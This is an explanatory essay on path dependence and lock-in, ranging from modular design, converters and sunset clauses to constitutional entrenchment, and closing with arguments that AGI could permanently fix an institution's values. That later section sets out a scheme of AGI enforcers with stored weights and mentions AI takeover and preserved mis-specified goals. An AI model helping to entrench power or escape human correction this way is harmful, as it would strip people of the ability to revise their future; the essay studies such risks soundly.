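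Suppose that a machine has four parts and that a new design for each is equally likely to make the machine better by 1 or worse by 1. If the parts work only as a matching set, the owner has to take all four new designs or none. All four succeed with probability 1/16, for a gain of 4, and exactly three succeed with probability 4/16, for a gain of 2. In the other cases she gains nothing by switching. The expected gain is

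$$\tfrac{1}{16}\times 4 + \tfrac{4}{16}\times 2 = 0.75$$

A designer who can replace each of four parts separately keeps the successes and rejects the failures, for an expected gain of $4\times\tfrac{1}{2} = 2$. Baldwin and Clark show more generally that if the gains follow a normal distribution, dividing a system into $n$ equal modules multiplies the value of a round of redesign by $\sqrt{n}$.

In the example, modularity is worthwhile only if fixing the connections and testing the parts costs less than 1.25 extra. It also makes it harder to achieve improvements that require changing two parts and the connection between them together. In 1990, Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark studied the makers of machines that print circuits onto silicon chips. Established firms handled improvements in components well, but repeatedly lost their lead when a new generation of machines changed how the components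 worked together.

A connection can also commit more people than its designers expect. *Social shaping of information infrastructure* (Monteiro and Hanseth, 2018, but dating from the mid-1990s) describes plans for electronic prescriptions in Norway. The pharmacies wanted each prescription to carry the drug number they used for their own stock, and nobody objected to a six-digit code. But doctors did not use those numbers. To supply them, somebody would have to produce a special version of the pharmacies' list every month, because the original contained the pharmacies' profit margins. Suppliers of doctors' software would also have to adapt their products, and the organisation in charge of the list was not part of the project.

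### Converters and the installed base

A standard connection becomes difficult to change once it has a large installed base, meaning the equipment and users that already follow the standard. Monteiro and Hanseth explain that a new version compatible with the old one lets people switch one at a time, but limits what designers can change. An incompatible version removes that limit, but people must then either all switch on the same day, as Sweden's drivers did, start a separate network with few users at first, or install converters between the old and new versions.

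Engineers began working in 1990 on a new version of the Internet Protocol, the rules for addressing and sending data. Even a modest revision required changes to 58 other standards, and Monteiro and Hanseth thought in the 1990s that the Internet was approaching irreversibility. They were partly too pessimistic, since roughly half of Google's users connect through the new version some thirty years later, but most networks still have to support both versions.

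Converters can let an old system and a new one work together for a long time. In a 1988 article, Paul David and Julie Ann Bunn studied their role in electricity supply. Thomas Edison's companies supplied city centres with direct current, while rivals used alternating current, which could travel much further. From around 1890, the rotary converter could turn alternating current into direct current. A company could then supply an old district from a distant new power station, and customers there could keep their direct-current motors. Direct-current supply in New York ended only in 2007.

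David and Bunn argue that the converter also helped to settle the contest. The main obstacle to alternating current had been the direct-current equipment that people would have to scrap. The converter let them keep it, so alternating current took over generation and long-distance transmission. Direct current survived for its existing users but could no longer win back the market.

Converters can also delay a worthwhile change. The new Internet Protocol was meant to relieve a shortage of addresses. In the meantime, engineers developed equipment that lets a household share one address, which kept the old version usable and gave network owners less reason to replace it. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in a 1992 model that imperfect converters can leave people worse off overall, because some users buy a converter instead of joining a common standard.

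### Taking a telephone number along

Portability reduces what people lose when they leave. Before regulators required it, telephone customers who changed companies had to give up their number and tell everyone they knew the new one. American mobile customers have been able to keep their numbers since November 2003. Minjung Park found in a 2011 study that prices then fell by about 1% for the smallest calling plans and by nearly 7% for the largest. Customers who stayed also gained, because their company had to take the risk of losing them more seriously.

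A right to leave may achieve little if using it takes weeks. Sean Lyons compared countries and found that portability lowered prices and led more people to switch when the transfer took five days or less, but not when it took longer.

Portability helps customers switch, but it doesn't ensure that alternatives survive. Mengze Shi, Jeongwen Chiang and Byong-Duk Rhee (2006) found that Hong Kong's phone market became more concentrated after number portability. Large networks attracted customers by charging less for calls within the network, and portability made these networks easier to join. Where returns increase with adoption, easier switching may therefore help the leader win sooner.

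### What diversity costs

The main objection to these safeguards is that diversity sacrifices scale and learning. According to *Genetic Diversity in Major Farm Crops on the Farm and in Reserve*, American maize productivity rose by about 3% a year for fifty years while the genetic base of the country's crops narrowed. The blight's losses in one season equalled about five years of gains at that rate. But Texas cytoplasm did not cause the rise in yields, which continued after seed companies gave it up. Its main benefit was cheaper seed. A crop can be uniform in several ways, some of which contribute little to its success.

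The objection is stronger in manufacturing. Suppose two technologies start out equal, and the unit cost of each falls by 20% each time its total output doubles. The next table compares the costs after splitting a given total output between them with the costs after giving it all to one.

| Minority's share | Leader's unit cost | Minority's unit cost | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
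| 1% | 1.00 | 4.40 | 1.04 |
| 10% | 1.03 | 2.10 | 1.14 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Splitting use evenly between two technologies adds 25% to the total cost. Keeping one at a 1% share as insurance adds only 4%, but it leaves that technology more than four times as expensive as the leader, so people could not switch to it quickly without a large loss.

An alternative is not worth keeping when its yearly cost exceeds the yearly chance of needing it multiplied by the loss it would prevent. Suppose an epidemic like that of 1970 comes once in fifty years and destroys 15% of each harvest until farmers have resistant seed, which takes one year with normal lines in reserve but might take five without them. The reserve saves 60% of one harvest every fifty years, so it is worth up to 1.2% of the crop each year. If farmers also planted half their land with normal maize every year, they might avoid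 half of the loss in the one bad year that remains. That is worth only 0.15% of the crop a year, or somewhat more if scattered fields also slow the spread of spores.

For maize, then, a reserve was worth much more than an even mix, because the seed companies could multiply the reserved seed in a season. Continued use becomes more valuable relative to a reserve when skills disappear as quickly as they did with Fogbank. Where people benefit mainly from doing the same thing, as drivers do, parallel use may be unworkable.

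## Rules that make later revision possible

Seed companies could keep two types of maize, but a country usually can't keep two versions of a law and let people choose, because a law binds everyone, including those who voted against it. Legislators have to keep later change possible through the procedures they use to make, review and end decisions.

### Why political arrangements harden

Pierson (2000) argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* that increasing returns matter at least as much in politics as in the economy and are often stronger there. A worker with a bad employer can look for another job, and an inventor with a better product needs only enough money to sell it, but someone proposing a better pension law has to persuade a majority. Meanwhile, other people learn skills that suit the existing law and make plans that rely on it, so replacing it gets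 harder every year.

Politics also has a form of self-reinforcement that Arthur's model of competing technologies lacks. A party in power can rewrite the rules in its own favour, for example by redrawing electoral districts to turn a narrow win into a safe majority.

Elections shorten politicians' time horizons, because a change of course usually costs money now and brings its benefits after the next vote. In 1981 an adviser asked David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, to deal with the long-term deficit of Social Security, the public pension system. Stockman did not want to waste political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010.

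People who benefit from a policy also organise to defend it. Andrea Campbell showed in 2003 that older Americans became more politically active as Social Security grew, and that many wrote to Congress when politicians threatened to cut it. Large organisations can last a long time. Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's list of 58 American associations that had at some point enrolled more than 1% of the population (or 0.5% for single-sex groups). When she counted, 26 were still above that level, and 16 of those had reached it by the 1940s. Some may have lasted simply because their members liked belonging.

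Some rules are deliberately made hard to change. A governing party expects to lose power one day, so it may limit what its successors can change, even if that also limits what it can change itself.

### Laws that end by themselves

An ordinary law stays in force until somebody repeals it. A *sunset clause* sets a date on which the law ends unless the legislature renews it. Suppose two chambers and a president must all agree to renew or repeal a law, and each is independently as likely to favour it as to oppose it. An ordinary law survives unless all three want to repeal it, so its chance of surviving is 7 in 8. With a sunset clause, it survives only if all three want to renew it, so the chance falls to 1 in 8. The clause makes a difference only when the three disagree, and then it ends the law whether the law is good or bad.

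Thirty-six American states passed laws between 1976 and 1981 that scheduled government agencies for abolition unless legislators renewed them. The political scientist Richard Kearney reported in 1990 that a dozen of these states had repealed or suspended their laws. Texas kept its law and still reviews most agencies about every 12 years. By the reviewing commission's own count, legislators have abolished about 40 agencies since 1977 and merged or transferred about 50 more. Most agencies survive, often with changes to how they work.

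A deadline can force a real review if people have learned something since the last deadline. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave investigators temporary powers to demand business records, and extended them several times. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was using these powers to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. When the powers next expired, in June 2015, Congress restored them only with a ban on bulk collection.

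In 1978, after the Watergate scandal, the US Congress passed a law providing for independent counsels to investigate senior officials, and gave it a five-year limit. Republicans turned against the law when a counsel investigated the Reagan administration, and Democrats did when another investigated President Clinton. By 1999 even Kenneth Starr, Clinton's investigator, advised Congress not to renew it, and it expired without anyone having to assemble a majority for repeal.

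Renewal can also become routine. Under a 1976 law, an American national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since. The president decides whether an emergency continues, but would lose the powers it grants if it ended. The same law required each chamber of Congress to meet every six months to consider ending any emergency, and for about forty years neither did so.

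Letting a programme's legal authorisation expire may have little effect if the money keeps coming. In 2024 Congress provided \$516 billion for programmes whose authorisation had expired, according to the Congressional Budget Office. Deadlines can also end things that nobody meant to end. In 2019 Texas legislators could not agree on a bill about the state's plumbing board, so the board lost its legal basis. The governor kept it going with emergency powers dating from a hurricane two years earlier.

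A sunset clause works best when someone other than the holder of the power decides whether to renew it, when evidence will arrive before the expiry date, and when people could accept what happens if no one acts. The last condition is hard to meet for a constitution.

### How long constitutions last

Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to expire after 19 years. He had calculated that by then half of the adults alive at its adoption would be dead, and he thought the dead should not govern the living. James Madison replied that a country might be left without a government if people failed to agree on a new constitution in time.

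New Hampshire's constitution of 1784 provided for a convention every seven years to consider revisions, and stayed in force in the meantime. According to *The Endurance of State Constitutions* (Friedman, 2014), the convention of 1791 revised the document so thoroughly that voters turned down another convention for decades. Since 1964 the legislature has also been able to propose amendments, which two thirds of those voting must approve. The constitution is still in force. Its predecessor had no procedure for amendment and lasted eight years, but it was only meant to serve until the war with Britain ended, and Friedman calls the study anecdotal.

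Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, studied 792 national constitutions adopted since 1789. The constitutions lasted 17 years on average. About half had ended by year 18, and only 19% were expected to last 50 years. The average was 32 years in Western Europe but about 12 in Latin America, where the Dominican Republic had had 29 constitutions. In their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, they report that half last more than 19 years, the term after which Jefferson thought a constitution should expire.

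Elkins wrote in the blog post *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* that the risk of replacement rises until a constitution is about fifteen years old and then falls. Constitutions may become harder to replace as they age. Or the fragile ones may be replaced first, which would lower the average risk among those that remain even if no single constitution became any safer.

Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions that were easier to amend tended to last longer. They measured ease of amendment by estimating which procedures went with frequent amendments, after allowing for wars, coups and other influences. Constitutions one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of reaching age fifty, compared with 13% for those one standard deviation harder. Constitutions that allowed courts to review laws also lasted longer, perhaps because judges can adapt a text by reinterpreting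 it.

These figures show a strong association, but they do not establish that an easier amendment rule would save a given constitution. Drafters who trust one another may choose easier rules and also have fewer reasons to fight later. Elkins and colleagues filled gaps in their data with averages and did not adjust their margins of error to reflect that their measure of ease was itself an estimate. Both choices make the results look more certain than they are. *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* (2016) also notes that Lee Epstein and Andrew Martin severely criticized the book's methods.

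Two of the three researchers, Ginsburg and Melton, later changed their minds about how much the rule matters. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), they found that the rule predicts constitutional change less well than "amendment culture", which they measured by how often a country had amended its previous constitution. Other researchers are divided. *Social Capital, Institutional Rules, and Constitutional Amendment Rates* lists six studies that found rigid rules reduced the number of amendments and four that found no effect.

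If easy amendment does prolong a constitution's life, it may do so by letting leaders remove limits on their own power. Elkins and colleagues see ambitious leaders as the main threat to constitutions. Brazil's constitution barred Getúlio Vargas from re-election, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued another. In the 1990s and 2000s, presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia instead obtained amendments that let them stand again, which is why their constitutions survived. A long life therefore shows that a constitution can be adapted, but not that it still restrains anyone.

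### Commitment in stages

A government that doesn't know whether something new is safe can release it in steps, making a new decision at each one. Drug companies usually test a medicine on a few dozen people, then a few hundred, then larger groups before regulators allow its sale.

Suppose a product has a 20% chance of a serious flaw, and each of two trial stages has a 50% chance of revealing it. If people stop whenever they find the flaw, the chance that a flawed product reaches full use falls to 5%. If they stop only half the time when they find it, the chance is about 11%.

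Trials may fail to stop because they give some people a reason to continue them. Suppose a pilot programme pays 1,000 people \$5,000 a year each, and ten million taxpayers share the cost. If it ends, each recipient loses \$5,000 a year and each taxpayer saves 50 cents. Whatever the results, the recipients will write to their representatives to keep the programme, and few taxpayers will write to end it.

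In 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, on condition that its maker ran a further trial. In 2019 that trial showed no benefit. The agency proposed to withdraw the drug in 2020, but the company contested this, and Makena kept its approval until April 2023. A law passed in late 2022 lets the agency require such a trial to be under way before it grants this kind of approval, while the company still has a reason to cooperate.

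Stockholm avoided the problem by ending its trial of congestion charges before deciding whether to keep them, so opponents did not have to win a repeal. From January to July 2006, the city charged drivers for entering or leaving the centre, and traffic fell by about a fifth. The charges then stopped as planned, and most of the traffic came back. Polls before the trial had shown most residents against the charges, but in September 53% of the city's voters supported them, and the charges returned in 2007. Edinburgh and Manchester held votes on similar charges without a trial, and at least 74% of voters in each city rejected them. The cities differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, and Stockholm's voters may have learned that the charges worked or may just have got used to them.

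### When easy rules abolish the means of change

If a majority can easily change any rule, it can also change the rules that would let a later majority undo its work. In 2010 the Fidesz party won 53% of the vote in Hungary and 68% of the seats in parliament, more than the two thirds needed to amend the constitution. One clause required a four-fifths vote to approve the procedure for drafting a new constitution, but parliament could repeal that clause by two thirds, and it did. In 2011 Fidesz and its allies adopted a new constitution using only their own votes. They also put many policies into laws that later parliaments can change only by a two-thirds vote.

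A safeguard is only as strong as the easiest way around it. Hungary's four-fifths rule in practice required only a two-thirds majority in parliament, which a party could win with little more than half of the vote.

One remedy is to require a second vote on a constitutional amendment after an election. Greece does this to give the public a say, but *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* reports that Greeks vote according to their general political loyalties and that amendments normally play no role. The election still forces a temporary majority to win twice before it can amend the constitution.

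In March 1933 Germany's parliament, the Reichstag, passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws by itself, even against the constitution. The vote was 444 to 94, more than the two thirds that a constitutional change required, though the Communist deputies were under arrest or in hiding. The Act had a sunset clause that would have ended it in 1937, but by then the Nazis controlled the Reichstag, which renewed it.

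Article 79(3) of West Germany's Basic Law of 1949 forbids any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, the states' basic role in making federal law, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 protects human dignity. Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state in which all public authority comes from the people and the law binds the government and the courts. A two-thirds majority in each chamber of parliament can amend the rest, and has done so more than sixty times.

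The constitution has therefore changed often, while a small core has stayed fixed. It is harder to say whether the core has protected democracy, because no party hostile to democracy has had the votes to test it. The Constitutional Court has never struck down an amendment under Article 79(3). In 1970 it upheld one that allowed secret wiretapping without court review, though three of the eight judges dissented.

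Article 79(3) does not list itself among the things it protects, but most German constitutional lawyers think it protects itself implicitly, since otherwise parliament could repeal it and then abolish democracy. Article 146 allows the German people to replace the Basic Law by freely adopting a new constitution, although lawyers disagree about whether the fixed principles would limit what they could adopt.

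An unamendable clause can protect the wrong thing. In 1861 both houses of the US Congress approved an amendment that would have barred any later amendment giving Congress power over slavery in the states, but too few states ratified it. An unamendable clause can also fail if the court that enforces it stops doing so. Honduras had an unamendable ban on presidential re-election until judges set it aside in 2015, and the sitting president won a second term two years later.

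### Why people tie their own hands

Rigid rules can protect people whom a majority would like to silence or rob, and can make promises believable. Lenders who want a 5% return have to charge a king 31% if he refuses to repay one loan in five, but only 7% if he refuses one in fifty. A king who gives parliament control over taxes loses the power to seize his subjects' wealth, but can borrow at lower rates. The economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that this happened in England after the revolution of 1688. The government paid 14% on some loans in the 1690s and 3% by the 1730s, though historians dispute how much of the fall came from the new constitution.

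Some rigidity can therefore give people more choices later. The king has given up one option and gained others he could not otherwise have had.

### What to fix, and who decides

One test for whether to fix a rule is to ask whether people who came to regret a change could still reverse it.

| Change | How people could reverse it | Should it be hard to make? |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a tax | Elect another government | No |
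| Cancelling elections | Revolt, or persuade the rulers | Yes |
| Banning opposition parties and newspapers | Win without any means of campaigning | Yes |
| Letting the government dismiss judges at will | Win elections that no independent court supervises | Yes |
| Requiring two thirds to change a tax | Win two thirds of the seats | Yes, it should itself need two thirds |

The rule in the last row would have prevented part of what happened in Hungary if its test counted voters instead of seats. A parliament should not be able to demand more agreement from its successors than it had itself. The amendment rule needs the same protection, or a smaller majority could remove it first.

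This test leaves most policy open to change. It resembles the American legal scholar John Hart Ely's 1980 argument that judges should mainly keep the channels of political change clear. But people also have reason to entrench some rules that the test does not cover. A later parliament can abolish the death penalty but cannot bring back people who have been executed. A ban on torture or execution protects individuals from such irreversible harm, which can happen even while elections continue as usual.

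People will also disagree about what belongs on the list. Germany made its federal structure unamendable, but many democracies are not federal. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects that when judges settle such disputes, a few unelected people overrule everyone else. But if parliament settles them, the majority judges its own case. *America's Amoral Constitution* argues that no rule in the US Constitution is unamendable, and that this both contributes to the constitution's legitimacy and threatens liberal democracy.

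Delaying a rule change can reduce what the people who decide on it gain, though no arrangement makes them neutral. Under the Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, a change in the pay of members of Congress takes effect only after the next election. If a country applied the same delay to term limits, a president could lift the limit for successors but not for himself. The presidents who obtained amendments in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia would then have had much less reason to ask for them.

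A fixed rule also needs people who will defend it. Elkins and colleagues describe resistance to a president as a coordination problem, which a written rule eases by making clear to everyone what counts as a violation. Mexico's constitution of 1917 limits presidents to one term, and Elkins and colleagues credit its survival largely to Mexicans' respect for the document. The limit's simplicity also helps, because citizens can all see when a president stays in office too long, whereas they may argue for years about whether a law offends human dignity.

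## Lock-in of the long-term future

Mexico's one-term limit lasts because citizens would defend it, and every constitution so far has depended on people to uphold it. But people die, change their minds and raise children who disagree with them, so no ruler has ever settled a country's future for good. Some philosophers and AI researchers think advanced AI could remove this obstacle to permanent control, perhaps within decades. If so, the argument about small corrections applies to civilisation as a whole, and choices still open today could have effects for millions of years.

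### How an institution could keep its goals

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make this case in *AGI and Lock-in*. It depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less all the intellectual work that people do. The philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, retells their argument with an imaginary country, company or alliance that dominates the world and wants to preserve a constitution indefinitely. It would take four steps:

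1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it.
2. It gives the AGI the means to do so. For example, all police and military AIs might obey the constitution, stop anyone from building AIs that don't, and refer unclear cases to the AGI.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in many places.
4. It regularly restarts an original copy to check that the AGIs in service, which keep learning, still have the original goal.

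The text of a constitution is easy to preserve because anyone can print another copy, but when judges die, their successors may read the same words differently. MacAskill compares the fourth step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant. A stored AGI would also keep unwritten knowledge of the kind that the makers of Fogbank lost.

Storage is probably the easiest part. Suppose the institution keeps five copies, each with an independent 1% chance of destruction every year, and replaces any lost copy at the end of the year. The chance of losing all five in the same year is one in ten billion, or about one in 10,000 over a million years. But if a war that would destroy all five has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year, the chance of losing them all within a million years is about 63%. The institution would therefore need to keep its copies far apart,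 and eventually on other planets.

Training the AGI is much more doubtful. Researchers do not yet know how to make sure that an AI has exactly the goal its makers intended, and if they got it slightly wrong, the other three steps would preserve the mistake. The check against the original is also difficult, because an original copy has no information about events since its training. It must learn a great deal before it can judge a new case, and it may change as it learns. The institution could use a fresh copy of the original for each case, so that these changes never build up. That would keep the verdicts consistent, but the drafters might still have disagreed with them.

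Two countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty, if each could verify that the other's military and police AIs would obey it. MacAskill thinks that some such treaties would benefit both sides by sparing them a war, and that they need not last forever.

Holden Karnofsky, who argued in a series of essays that this may be the most important century in history, counts lock-in among the weakest parts of his case. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls his main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and says no in-depth technical report supports it. He relied partly on informal notes by Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*.

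### Other ways the future could settle

MacAskill adds several mechanisms to this one. Some would give people more control over the distant future:

- *Very long lives.* If Stalin could have made AIs that closely imitated him, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself and never died.
- *Designed successors.* Most future minds will probably be AIs, and their designers will choose what they want. A dictator has no need to spy on a population that he has designed to approve of him. Even a free society might give its successors its own moral views and so lose the fresh start that each generation now gets.
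- *Self-modification.* People may learn to edit their own beliefs. A zealot could make his faith immune to evidence, or give himself a wish to obey his teacher together with a wish to keep that wish.

Other mechanisms would remove the disruptions that have upset past plans. Once people have invented nearly everything they can, new technology will no longer overturn the existing order. A single world power would have no rivals to force it to change. If territory becomes much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever holds it first can keep it. MacAskill thinks this could be true of star systems because of the distances between them. Sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy would take only minutes or hours of the sun's energy output. The groups that are strongest or richest when this becomes possible might therefore hold most of the universe's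 resources permanently.

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, which measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average, to fall by about a third this century. He expects most of that fall to come from causes other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. This overall estimate is his personal judgement.

The variance could fall by a third in quite different ways. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, and an observer now thinks the two equally likely. The variance falls by a third if by 2100 she thinks one of them is 79% likely. It also falls by a third on average if the century has a one-in-three chance of settling the question completely and otherwise changes nothing. Only the second case involves lock-in, so we can't infer from the estimate how likely MacAskill thinks lock-in is. An observer in 2100 will also have learned some things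 that were already bound to happen, which reduces her uncertainty without making the future less open.

### Ten years, then twenty, then forty

Rulers who cannot yet make their power permanent might keep it long enough to develop the means to do so. MacAskill calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. Suppose the leaders of a new world government can very probably hold power for 10 years. They use that time to make a further 20 years very likely, then use those 20 years to secure another 40, and so on. They could pass the point of no return long before anyone had the technology for permanent rule.

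Whether this works depends on how fast the risk falls. If $q_k$ is the risk of losing power in term $k$, the chance of surviving $n$ terms is

$$(1-q_1)(1-q_2)\cdots(1-q_n)$$

Ten terms that start at 10 years and keep doubling last 10,230 years in total.

| Risk of losing power | Chance of lasting 10,230 years | Chance of lasting forever |
|---|---|---|
| 10% every ten years | Practically zero | 0% |
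| 10% in every term | 35% | 0% |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on | 74% | 0% |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on | 81% | 81% |

Rulers have a chance of staying in power forever only if their risks of losing it in each future term add up to a finite total. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each term, the total is 20%. If it instead falls to a half, a third, a quarter of its first value and so on, it approaches zero, but the total still grows without limit, so the rulers eventually lose power.

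"Sooner or later" can be a very long time. Even with a 10% risk in every term, the rulers have a 4% chance of lasting thirty terms, or more than ten billion years. This is possible because each term is twice as long as the one before. A 10% risk over the first term is about 1% a year, but over the tenth term, which lasts 5,120 years, it is only about 0.002% a year. A constant risk per term therefore means that the yearly risk halves from one term to the next. For the risk per term to halve too, the yearly risk has to fall by three quarters each term.

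History offers little evidence of anything like that. The lower risk that Elkins found for older constitutions may only reflect that fragile ones fail early. MacAskill lists rulers who crushed their opponents, but several did not last. Mary I burned Protestants in the 1550s, and a few years later Elizabeth I was executing Catholics. Pol Pot told his party to purify itself in 1978 and lost power early in 1979. The campaign against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, had a more lasting result. Crusaders sent by the Pope killed about 200,000 people between 1209 and 1229, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. Permanently destroying an alternative may be easier than keeping a ruler in power forever.

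Escape velocity depends on mechanisms like AGI-run institutions, because the yearly risk would fall so fast only if they worked. It is therefore not a separate reason to expect lock-in, but it does mean that the decisive moment could come before those mechanisms exist. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may already have passed such a point. Their liberal values have survived in recognisable form for 250 years, and could last far longer if the United States leads in AI and builds those values into the institutions that follow.

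### Do effects wash out?

Many people who care about the distant future expect the effects of nearly everything people do today to *wash out* and make no predictable difference to it. They make an exception for preventing human extinction.

MacAskill replies that extinction is not so exceptional. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at around 50%. If both chances are 50%, the chance that another civilisation replaces us is 75%. If the replacements would be as good as we are, preventing extinction is worth only a quarter as much as it seems. Anyone who values it more must believe that human civilisation would be better than its replacements, which is a prediction about how good the distant future will be. The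 same is true of preventing an AI takeover, since the AIs would probably build their own civilisation.

This shows only that some sceptics are inconsistent, not that effects last. A consistent sceptic could accept the conclusion and stop worrying about AI takeover. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper that Forethought also published, describes this position. People who held it would aim only to ensure that some civilisation that began with humans survives, even one made up of AIs. They would have no reason to work on AI alignment, the effort to make AIs pursue the goals people intend.

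A related objection is that civilisation has always been changing. MacAskill compares it to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends up in one slot. The comparison holds only if the sources of change are dying out. The mechanisms he describes are reasons to think they will, but nearly all the sources would have to end. Suppose there are six, including death, rebellion, invention and foreign rivals, and each has an 80% chance of ending. If the chances are independent, the probability that all six end is only 26%. If all six would end only through the same breakthrough, the probability is 80%. The likelihood of lock-in therefore depends heavily on whether AGI would be that breakthrough.

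### Competition and control

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that immortality does not keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. Software does not age, but it also changes and stops working properly over time. Hanson also doubts that one AI could leap ahead of all others and take over the world. Even if one did, he expects it to face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

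Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument relies on more than immortality. Their institution would also check itself against stored originals, which no city or nation has been able to do. Lock-in that lasted a billion years would also be long enough for most purposes. MacAskill thinks a small lead could be enough, without a sudden leap, if progress keeps accelerating. A country whose AI doubles in capability every year is only 1.4 times as capable as a rival six months behind it, but 64 times as capable if the doubling takes a month. Hanson's doubt about whether an AI would keep its goals is harder to answer, because nobody has yet built an AGI to test it on.

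David Manheim (2025), in *But is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, argues that even if some effects last, people may be unable to tell which ones to aim for. They know the likely causes of extinction and some ways to reduce them. But he sees no single way to control the value of the future, and he thinks most attempts to improve it would help in some futures and do harm in others.

One commenter replied that people could determine what happens by building powerful AI agents with stable goals. Derek Shiller suggested more generally that better technology will help people design institutions that perpetuate themselves. Manheim answered that giving AIs well-understood goals is the alignment problem, and that most people already count solving it as preventing catastrophe. He added that powerful agents with simple goals would almost certainly produce a terrible outcome.

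The replies show how somebody might gain lasting control, but not how anyone else could predict what that person will do with it. MacAskill is most persuasive about how control would be used when he discusses dictatorship. He thinks that people who seize absolute power are more likely than others to be sadistic or narcissistic, and a dictator never has to listen to an opposing argument. If so, preventing a world dictatorship would be good in most futures, even if nobody can say what the best society would look like. Another commenter, Nick Laing, listed lasting improvements that people made by changing the laws of their own time, such as the abolition of slavery and votes for women. These have lasted for a century or two, which is encouraging but is little evidence about the next million years.

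### The long reflection

If civilisation may soon settle on a course, one response is to delay that until people know what they want. In passages that Hanson quotes from *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill describes an ideal he calls the *long reflection*. People would first make the world stable and safe, then spend perhaps many centuries working out what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible, such as fixing their values or spreading to the stars.

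Before and during this period, MacAskill wants to keep options open through free speech, political experiments and cultural diversity. He also suggests international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops a company from dominating a market. He acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", in which people must lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in. Germany did something similar on a smaller scale when it made the core of its constitution unamendable.

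Hanson objects that a power strong enough to hold back every country and company could also impose its own values on them. He thinks competition may make values converge in the long run, but a central authority would make them converge much faster. He also doubts that expert deliberation has changed people's values much so far. If it hasn't, the reflection would have little benefit.

The longer the reflection lasts, the more likely it is that somebody seizes the central power. A chance of one in a thousand each year would become 39% over five centuries. Like a would-be dictator, the people who protect the reflection therefore need their yearly risk of losing control to fall fast enough to keep the total risk low.

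Unchecked competition between societies also has dangers. MacAskill points out that having more children or faster economic growth does not make a society morally better, and he fears that the ideologies with the strongest armies would suppress the rest. A world without a central power might therefore also end up with a single set of values that nobody chose.

### One month at a time

In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill proposes a way to begin that needs much less power. *Viatopia* is his word for a society on track to reach one of the best possible outcomes. People do not need to agree on that outcome beforehand, because they can work out what it is once they reach viatopia.

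MacAskill's route puts escape velocity to good use. As AI begins to improve very quickly, the leading country would pause the most advanced development for one month. Its leaders may then decide that they need another month, and later perhaps several more. The country could begin without waiting for a treaty, and it would make each decision with the latest information and with better AI advice than anyone has today. MacAskill also imagines a convention of all countries that has one month to write a constitution for a world with AGI. If a month is too short, the delegates could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then negotiate again.

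The pause has a sunset clause, so it ends and AI development resumes unless somebody renews it. If each renewal has a 90% chance, the pause has only a 31% chance of lasting a full year. For it to last much longer, renewal has to become more likely each time. MacAskill hopes it will, because people who reflect a little may see the need to reflect more. One commenter doubted the comparison with dictators because a dictator's power helps him gain more power, while a pause may change what the people in charge want, in either direction.

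The leading country's head start also limits how long it can pause alone. If it is three months ahead, it can renew a one-month pause twice before its rivals catch up. To pause longer without falling behind, it needs them to pause too.

Two other comments identify weaknesses in the plan. One is that people who want fast progress may oppose even a one-month pause if its supporters openly hope it will become a long one. The other is that a series of constitutions that last a month, then a year and then longer could turn into gradual lock-in. That would depend on who could refuse to renew them, as with the American emergency over Iran.

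### When avoiding catastrophe is not enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a simpler rule, *Maxipok*, under which anyone who wants to help the distant future should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome". An OK outcome is one without an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a drastic and permanent loss of humanity's potential. *Beyond Existential Risk* tests the rule with a hypothetical case in which new biological weapons create a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would permanently make civilisation more authoritarian and less diverse, which would lower its value by 5%.

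Let $P$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and $K$ the value of the future if people do avoid it. With subscripts $g$ for the government and $b$ for doing nothing, the gain from the government is

$$(P_g - P_b)K_b + P_g(K_g - K_b)$$

If a free future is worth 100, the first part is $0.01\times 100 = 1$, and the second is $1\times(95-100) = -5$. Under Maxipok, only the first part counts, so the government is the better choice, even though it makes the future worse by 4 overall. If the risk of extinction were above 5%, the government would make the future better overall.

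Bostrom's rule would still work well if nearly all futures were either almost worthless or about equally good, because then only the chance of a good one would matter. The paper considers three reasons to believe this:

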